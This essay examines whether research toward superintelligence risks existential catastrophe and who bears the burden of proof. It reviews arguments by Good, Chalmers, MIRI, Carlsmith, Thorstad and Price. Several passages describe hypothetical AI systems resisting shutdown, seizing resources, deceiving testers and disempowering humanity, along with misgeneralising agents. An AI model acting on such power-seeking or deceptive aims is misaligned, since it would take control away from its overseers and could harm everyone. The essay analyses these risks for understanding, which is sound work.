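# Whether research toward highly capable AI is dangerous, and who has to prove it

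## What is being claimed, and what a valid argument for it would be

Capabilities research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Some scientists and philosophers think this work, if it goes far enough, could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, so it should proceed with great care or stop. Others answer that nobody has given a good argument for this, or that the only way to find out whether the danger is real is to build AI systems and test them. The two sides disagree partly about AI itself and partly about what would count as a good argument about an event that has never happened, and which side has to provide one.

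### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a typical piece of capabilities research. Developers let a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and its results in mathematics, programming and science improve markedly.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which this failed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same rewards during training, so the researchers could not have determined from the agent's training record which of the two it had learned.

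Alignment research and capabilities research are hard to separate. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they rate highly. Researchers first presented this as an alignment technique, but a participant in the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* had the impression that it also made models a good deal more capable. Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. If so, a rule such as "halt capabilities research and continue alignment research" is harder to specify than it seems.

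A superintelligence is an AI system much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best human chemists, lawyers, generals and AI researchers at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, many leading AI companies openly aim to build a superintelligence within the coming decade.

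An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) discusses Bostrom's definition and notes that "extinction" is easier for most people to understand. A plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

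Writers on AI often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found this among both believers and critics. The difference matters because proof that AI could help cause thousands of deaths does not prove that it could kill everyone. The paper also separates two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance in making biological weapons, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The second route gets more attention in the literature, and most arguments about whether to build superintelligence depend on it.

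### Where the worry came from

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken ciphers with Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a machine good enough at designing machines would set off an "explosion" of improvement, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good spelled out the reasoning in a better-known paper of 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they could, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell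 them how to keep it under control. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the first organisation to treat keeping such a machine under control as a technical problem. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the organisation has called itself since 2013, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to see alignment as a problem within about three years, and the institute changed course.

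For two decades this was a debate among specialists. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, brought it to a much wider public. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the technology behind such systems, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The same year the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published an open letter on the risk of extinction, which academics and company executives signed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that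 in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent favoured the status quo. These figures measure how widespread the worry is, not whether it is correct. Prominent critics of the worry include the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, who spoke as a Meta executive. Swoboda and colleagues point out that critics have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so few scholars have set it out or tested it rigorously.

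### Valid arguments, sound arguments and strong ones

An argument, as philosophers use the word, consists of a conclusion and the premises that someone gives in its support. Here is a short one about AI:

1. Any AI system far more intelligent than people will escape their control.
2. Some company will build an AI system far more intelligent than people.
3. Therefore, some AI system will escape human control.

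This argument is valid, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. A valid argument can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. The AI argument above may well be unsound, because its first premise is doubtful. The premise uses the words "any" and "will", so a single superintelligence that stayed under control would make it false. Even then, the conclusion might be true for some other reason, since a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

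A looser argument is that a superintelligence could kill everyone and companies are trying to build one, so everyone will probably die. This is invalid because both premises could be true even if the companies fail or build something harmless. Adding the premise "if companies are trying to build something that could kill everyone, everyone will probably die" makes the argument valid, but gains very little because the new premise is as doubtful as the inference it replaces.

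It is easy to make an argument valid in this sense, and setting one out formally is useful mostly because it shows which premises are in doubt. Swoboda and colleagues do this with a favourite argument of the critics, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does today. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the talk and the investment.

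Few people arguing about future technology can honestly claim that their premises guarantee their conclusions. *Arguments and Inferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats validity as the extreme case on a scale of how strongly premises support a conclusion. Metcalf (2022), in *Arguments*, calls an argument strong if its premises, given what else we know, would make its conclusion probable, and cogent if the premises are also true. Most arguments about AI catastrophe are of this probabilistic kind. One might reason that training has sometimes given AI systems aims their makers did not intend, that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this, and that a far more capable system trained in the same way will therefore probably have unintended aims too. New evidence can weaken such an argument without showing that any premise is false, which it cannot do to a valid argument. For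 example, it might show that the problem shrinks as systems improve. The strength of a probabilistic argument also depends on what else its audience knows, so two careful people can rate the same one differently without either making a mistake.

The probability that all of an argument's premises are true also falls with each uncertain premise added. Metcalf gives the example of someone who is 67 percent confident in each of two independent premises. The chance that both are true is 0.67 × 0.67, or just under 45 percent, so the conclusion may be more likely false than true even though each premise is more likely true than false. With five independent premises at 80 percent each, the chance that all are true is about 33 percent.

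This arithmetic is easy to abuse, in two ways. Premises about AI are often not independent: if whatever makes one true tends to make the others true, the joint probability could be as high as 80 percent. And the product is only a floor under the conclusion. The full probability of a conclusion C, where A stands for all the premises holding together, is

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

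The second term covers every other way C could happen. Even if an argument about misaligned goals failed completely, AI might still cause a catastrophe through misuse.

### Four conclusions that people confuse

Suppose the chain of five premises is right and the chance of an existential catastrophe really is about one in three. Has the argument for danger succeeded? That depends on which of these claims it was for:

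1. An existential catastrophe from AI is possible.
2. It is likely enough to justify precautions.
3. It is probable unless researchers solve the safety problem first.
4. Capabilities research should stop.

A one-in-three chance of losing everything would justify many precautions. The same evidence can therefore justify precautions and count against the claim that catastrophe is probable, if "probable" means more likely than not.

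Possibility is the easiest to establish, because it takes only a coherent story that contradicts nothing we know. To justify precautions, one also needs at least a rough idea of the probability and some reason to think the precautions would work. In simple expected-value terms, a precaution is worth taking when the amount by which it lowers the probability of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds what we give up by taking it. If the loss is enormous, a tiny reduction is enough, but a precaution that doesn't lower the probability at all is a waste however large the loss. Bengio and colleagues describe the loss of human control over AI as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. They thereby make a case for taking precautions seriously without claiming that disaster is probable. Mitchell called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity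 "very unlikely and speculative". She doesn't rule the possibility out, but she denies that it deserves the attention it gets.

Good reasons for precaution do not show that disaster is probable. Airlines inspect aircraft that will almost certainly not crash. If a line of research had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, most people would want it very tightly controlled, and most of them would also agree that the research would probably turn out fine.

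The last step, from "probable unless safety comes first" to "stop", requires further premises about what stopping would do. The premises would be that governments could enforce a halt, that the work would not simply pass to less careful people, that researchers could solve the safety problem without more capable systems to study, and that the benefits lost in the meantime would not outweigh the gain in safety. Someone who expects alignment to be solved within a few years, with the help of better AI, can agree that disaster is probable unless safety comes first and still oppose a halt. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may think that is enough reason to stop.

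Calls to "stop" make different demands. MIRI holds that "the default outcome is human extinction" and wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban on superintelligence alone, which would allow most current AI work to continue. The ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement mentions extinction as a concern but gives no probability for it.

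### Two burdens of proof, and four positions

"The burden of proof is on you" can mean two things. The first is the evidential burden of proof, the duty to give reasons for a claim before others need to believe it. Anyone who makes a claim has this duty, whether they say that advanced AI will be safe or that it will kill us.

The practical burden of proof is the duty to show that an activity is safe before it may go ahead, or that it is dangerous before anyone may restrict it. In most countries, drug companies carry this burden because they must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would put AI developers in a similar position.

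Even if a critic of AI research cannot prove that it is dangerous, the developers may still be obliged to show that it is safe. Much of the misunderstanding in this dispute comes from treating these two burdens of proof as one. The four main positions differ over both.

MIRI and those who agree with it believe that building superhuman AI would probably end in disaster. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel named this thesis the "Scary Idea" in a critical 2010 essay. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that uncertainty about the probability of disaster is reason enough for caution, because the stakes are so high and there is no known method of control. Goertzel and others argue that theory cannot settle the question in advance, and that people will learn what the dangers are and how to avoid them through careful building and testing. Sceptics such as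 Mitchell argue that the danger has not been shown, and that such a large claim needs far better support before anyone reorganises research around it.

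## The argument that building superhuman AI would probably end in disaster

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that he could not find a clear written argument for this view, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Goertzel designs AI systems and aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with something like the breadth of human ability. He had held the title of director of research at SIAI, but by his own account the only research he directed there was on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that SIAI helped to fund. He asked readers to send a link if he had missed a clear argument, which started a quarrel about sources, and in the meantime he constructed one himself.

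*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers on both sides reason about AI risk, found at least one unstated premise behind 76 percent of their conclusions. A typical argument had five premises.

SIAI's thesis, as Goertzel understood it, was that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely bring the human race to an involuntary end. He found four ingredients in the case for it:

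1. Of all possible minds, very few would be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI whose values are only roughly human may soon have little or no respect for ours.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect our right to exist.

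Goertzel granted that the reasoning makes sense to someone who accepts the premises, but the argument is not yet valid. Its first premise is about all possible minds and its conclusion is about the few that people will actually build, so it needs another claim to connect them. A system could also have no respect for our right to exist and still leave us alone, as people do with most insects. Finally, a disaster need not be "highly likely" just because a takeoff is "fairly likely" and would be "highly likely" to go badly. If the chance of a takeoff is 60 percent and the chance that it then goes badly is 90 percent, the chance of disaster by this route is 54 percent.

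Here is a version that is valid, with figures chosen only for illustration:

1. If someone builds an advanced AGI without proof that it is safe, the chance of a hard takeoff is at least 80 percent.
2. If there is such a takeoff, the chance that the resulting superintelligence gives no real weight to human survival is at least 90 percent.
3. If it gives no weight to human survival, the chance that it kills everyone, because this helps it and nobody can prevent it, is at least 90 percent.
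4. Therefore, if someone builds an advanced AGI without proof that it is safe, the chance of human extinction is at least 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 percent.

Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. The claims about friendly minds and fragile values are now evidence for the 90 percent in the line about human survival, rather than premises.

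### Intelligence and goals

Many people expect that a machine far wiser than we are would understand that killing people is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If you program an AI to lose at chess, more intelligence will make it better at losing, but won't make it see that it ought to win or relieve poverty instead.

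As Carlsmith also notes, the thesis holds only "in principle". Intelligence and decency could still go together in the systems people actually build, and Goertzel has come to think that they do. He was undecided in 2010, but in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he argues that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals.

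Animals are weak evidence that intelligence brings warmth. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, so natural selection could have favoured warmth in them for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Carlsmith also points to the atrocities that strategic, intelligent humans have committed. Goertzel has a better case with language models, because they learn from human writing and their makers can influence their behaviour through training. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) replies that a system can predict humans without being like them, just as a person can model clouds without being like a cloud.

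The orthogonality thesis removes a reason for feeling safe without giving a reason to expect danger. The claim that few possible minds are friendly is meant to give that reason. In 2010 Goertzel found this claim reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced. He later made the stronger objection that nobody is going to pick a mind at random. He says people will instead build "mind children", which start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. MIRI replies that current methods search for any system that performs well, and that the result will in the relevant ways be closer to a random plan that happens to work than to a plan that brilliant people would write. Settling this requires knowing how far, and in which direction, training narrows the space of possible minds, not just what that space contains.

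Some people argue that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be a disaster. A machine that cared about human happiness, but not about freedom or truth, might keep everyone contentedly drugged. Goertzel doubts that value is so fragile, because human values have changed throughout history, take many forms today, and have survived. But all of those changes took place in creatures with human brains. MIRI holds that the values we share depend on complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI would lack unless somebody rebuilt it or found a substitute. If so, the variety of human cultures is little evidence of how values would shift in a mind without that machinery. It does show that a future can differ greatly from present values without being a disaster, a possibility that people who call value fragile sometimes overlook in their writing.

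### Reasons to seek power

Suppose an AI has the harmless goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. It would stop calculating them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and become more intelligent, since both would help it calculate more digits. Almost any other final goal would give an AI reason to adopt these same intermediate goals, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. People get in the way because they use resources that the AI could use, and because they might switch it off or build a rival.

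Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people trying to contain it.

MIRI argues that the danger lies in ambitious tasks themselves, whoever or whatever performs them. In its view, the vast majority of plans that would succeed at a very hard project, such as inventing a way to run a human mind at high speed on a computer, would involve seizing resources and eliminating threats, and carrying one out would kill everyone. This argument again relies on sampling plans at random. An actual AI system and its users would select among plans, and their selection might or might not exclude the lethal ones.

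The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that people have drawn far too much from instrumental convergence. Power may well help agents with many different goals, but it doesn't follow that those agents are likely to pursue it, and still less that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for disaster needs this last claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

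Thorstad then asks whether misalignment would make AI systems less scrupulous than he is. Some misalignment is nearly certain, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without killing anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to place far too little value on human control of the future, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. Thorstad knows of no example that comes close. One agent, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its makers wanted it to open chests. He considers these systems very simple, and expects such errors to become fewer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order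 to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than Thorstad thinks. The model's answer shows that it can tell what people would consider wrong, but a con artist can do that too. A system that planned to disempower people would have good reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad acknowledges when he discusses how hard it is to detect bad goals. His main point still holds, though. He doesn't rob the bank because of everything else he values, so whether a powerful AI would seize control depends on whether it has other values of that kind and how strong they are. Instrumental convergence makes an AI without decent values much more dangerous and adds little danger otherwise, but we can't use it to predict which kind of AI we will get.

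### How an intelligence explosion would work

The philosopher David Chalmers made Good's argument of 1965 precise in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ if it is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
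2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, the same holds for AI++.
4. So unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive before too long.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision to stop the research.

The argument is valid, and Chalmers defends each premise separately. He argues that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and because if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it much faster. The step to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that having children is not such a method, because getting better at conceiving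 them does not make them more intelligent. Machine learning probably is one, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ follows Good's reasoning. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers, so it can design a better system than they could. That system can design a better one still, and so on. The argument works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

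Recursive self-improvement can produce an intelligence explosion or level off, depending on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers offers a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If instead each gain is half the one before, starting at 10 percent, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 percent above where it began.

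Chalmers considers diminishing returns one of the most promising objections an opponent could raise. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) describes an exchange in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised it. Walsh also objects that being intelligent enough to do a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, by comparison with humans and mice, and Chalmers adds a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". That version needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of it, and other abilities we care about that tend to increase with it. Someone would still have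 to show separately that being good at programming goes along with being good at taking over the world.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't establish the hard takeoff in Goertzel's reconstruction. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument doesn't require it. An argument for a faster takeoff can add that computers also speed up. In an early calculation by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers cites, machines as intelligent as people take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, perhaps very far above human level.

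Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but saw no way to estimate the odds with confidence. He considered one very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. MIRI answers that human ability is a narrow target, and an AI that reaches it is unlikely to stay there for long. Speed, mathematical skill or computing power might each be enough to put it ahead. MIRI also cites the game of Go, in which AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once whether it has won, whereas some sciences, as Carlsmith notes, need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which take time. Those delays would slow a takeoff but wouldn't prevent one.

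### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version of the argument concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would involve. It does not require a hard takeoff. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

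| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability that all rows so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
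| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent when he made the report public in April 2021. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He told readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he put low and high figures into every row, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, which he later corrected to about 4.

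Each probability is conditional on the earlier rows, so multiplying them is correct even if the premises are not independent. Any dispute has to be about the inputs, and the two at 40 percent are the most open to dispute. Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to make systems that behave well in the situations they actually meet, which is a lower standard than perfect alignment. He expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless a system deceived its testers, and he regarded such deception as a fairly specific behaviour. On disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. People might well respond to such a disaster by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems.

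The 5 percent includes the chance that nobody builds these systems by 2070, while SIAI's Scary Idea concerns what happens if somebody does. A reader who assumes that companies can and will build them may set the first two rows to 100 percent. Carlsmith's other figures then give just under 10 percent, which is alarming but well short of probable. To reach 50 percent, this reader would also have to raise both 40 percent figures to 90 percent.

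### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares think figures that high are about right. The central thesis of their 2025 book is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas).

The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. They train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it is aiming at. Many different aims would produce equally good behaviour in training, and most of them are not the one the engineers intended. A superintelligence would then act in situations unlike any in its training, where aims that looked the same in training would lead to different behaviour. Most aims would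 be easier to achieve with the resources that people need to live, and a superintelligence would win any contest over those resources. Engineers normally learn from such failures, but nobody would survive this one to do so.

MIRI argued in a 2023 essay that developers cannot train a system against killing people by showing it real cases in which it killed people, so they have to use imperfect substitutes. Work at the frontier of science is by definition unlike the training examples, so good behaviour there has to come from more than practice on those examples. Complex new software usually fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and secure software has nearly always lagged far behind ordinary software. MIRI therefore thinks people should start out pessimistic about any new system whose failure would be a disaster, even before considering what is special about AI.

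This reasoning bears on the part of the argument that Goertzel found hardest to judge. He had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to go well if it began with an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. Software's record is a good reason to expect faults, but most faults make a program do its job badly or stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a fault that leaves the system's abilities intact but directs them at a goal its makers did not intend. Such faults do occur, as with the agent that collected keys and the one in the first section that went to the coin's old place. It is unclear whether they would persist in a system that understands perfectly well what its makers wanted, and whether they would be serious enough to kill people.

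Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a real computer only if our present physics is right, nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a mathematical goal, and he suspected that any general intelligence running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. These are good reasons not to wait for a proof, but they don't make it any safer to build without one. If the rest of the argument holds, the impossibility of proof makes matters worse. The 2025 thesis avoids this difficulty because it covers only current techniques and doesn't mention proof. Goertzel overlooks this restriction to current techniques when he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AGI as impossible. He is trying to build AGI by methods quite unlike today's language models, so he could accept the thesis and continue his work.

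Like Goertzel before them, some reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had trouble finding the argument. Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that the book's premises "aren't fully explained", and Jakub Kraus titled his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a short version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument is valid, so if humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The second premise, which is essentially the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, leaves unstated nearly everything this section has discussed.

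### The dispute over multiplying

The two sides disagree partly about how many premises the argument needs, since an argument with two looks less fragile than one with six. Sceptics say that a disaster which requires many things to happen in turn is unlikely, even if each is fairly likely. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt about his own scenario. It struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he expected visions of the future of that type generally to be wrong.

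Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People who estimate a long series of conditional steps tend not to properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many reassuring assumptions would have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does now. People are also reluctant to assign a probability as high as 98 percent to anything, so each added step lowers the final estimate, whatever the subject. And the conclusion can come true without every step happening.

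In response to these points, Carlsmith compressed the argument to three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also estimated the chances that things would go well. The results agreed, but he conceded that this was a weak check, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He added that a short argument can hide how many things must happen for disaster to follow.

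Carlsmith put the routes to disaster that skip a step at perhaps one or two percentage points, counting only those in which AI systems seek power. MIRI thinks such routes make up most of the total risk. In its view, survival requires many things to go right, so a single failure would be enough for disaster. If survival required five independent successes, each with an 80 percent chance, we would survive about 33 percent of the time and die the other 67. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example of five uncertain premises, but with survival and disaster swapped. The arithmetic is valid in both cases, so it cannot establish which one describes the real situation.

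One way to find out is to ask what happens if each step fails. Without a hard takeoff, AI systems could still overtake people gradually. Carlsmith's argument allows for that, so MIRI is right on this point that the disaster could happen in other ways. But if alignment turns out to be so easy that even careless companies manage it, almost all the ways AI systems could take power against their makers' wishes are ruled out, because they depend on the AI being misaligned.

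*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone into five groups, according to who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Critch and Tsimerman observe that humanity must prevent all five to survive. But the list shows little about the total risk without an estimate of how likely each route is. Five routes with a 1 percent chance each, for example, give a total chance of less than 5 percent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several writers who would replace the argument's single chain of steps with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace every combination of events that could make a system fail. A fault tree would at least show which failures are necessary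 for disaster and which could be replaced by another failure.

MIRI gives one more reason for assigning a high probability to disaster. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people can't claim a 50 percent chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or lose. On this view, good futures are like winning tickets, very few among all the futures a superintelligence could bring about. But counting tickets gives the odds in a lottery only because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn. Developers train AI systems to make some outcomes far more likely than others, and counting the outcomes cannot show how well the training works.

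## The argument that uncertainty alone calls for caution

Someone who cannot tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent or 90 percent may still have good reason to be careful. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down. This argument for caution holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as its probability is too high to ignore. But it is hard to say how high that is, or how anyone could know that the risk from AI has reached it.

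### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks nearly everyone accepts this about aircraft and operating theatres, but that even well-qualified people forget it in public debate. He offers his title as a slogan to remind them.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in the cold and argued for hours the night before the launch that it should be delayed. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the physicist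 Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, a typical launch would very probably succeed, but no airline would accept that risk on its flights.

Price compares AI with commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. Even this limit is lax when measured by expected deaths, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, 40 million times as many as the same chance of killing 200 people in a plane crash.

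However, expected deaths leave out what people gain by taking the risk. This issue also arose with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a physics experiment that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* grants that the scientific benefits might make it too strict to demand a risk far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. It adds that benefits can make a risk worth taking, but can never make it negligible.

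Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss the danger when some of the field's leading scientists were worried. He doesn't claim to know that the editors were wrong about the danger. He also draws a conclusion about which side bears the burden of proof.

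The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had data on it, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that are supposed to escape control. Price acknowledges that the link between expert and technology is looser for AI. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough and disputed probabilities, and that waiting for better ones is itself a choice. That is true, but some probabilities are much rougher than others. The two estimates for the shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand, but one group had examined the seals.

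### Chappell's argument

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, set out what he calls an "ultra-minimal" argument for worrying about AI:

1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops superintelligence. We can't be confident that this is more than a decade away, and we should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it happens within five years.
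2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a serious possibility that humanity will gradually lose its power.
4. When there is a credible risk that people will soon lose control of their future or die out, they should urgently investigate it and pay for precautions. Even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.
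5. Therefore, AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell's conclusion is much weaker than MIRI's. He doesn't claim that disaster is probable or that anyone should stop building AI. He leaves open what form the precautions should take, since he is addressing people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all. A government could claim to have accepted his conclusion whether it merely paid for more safety research or banned superintelligence.

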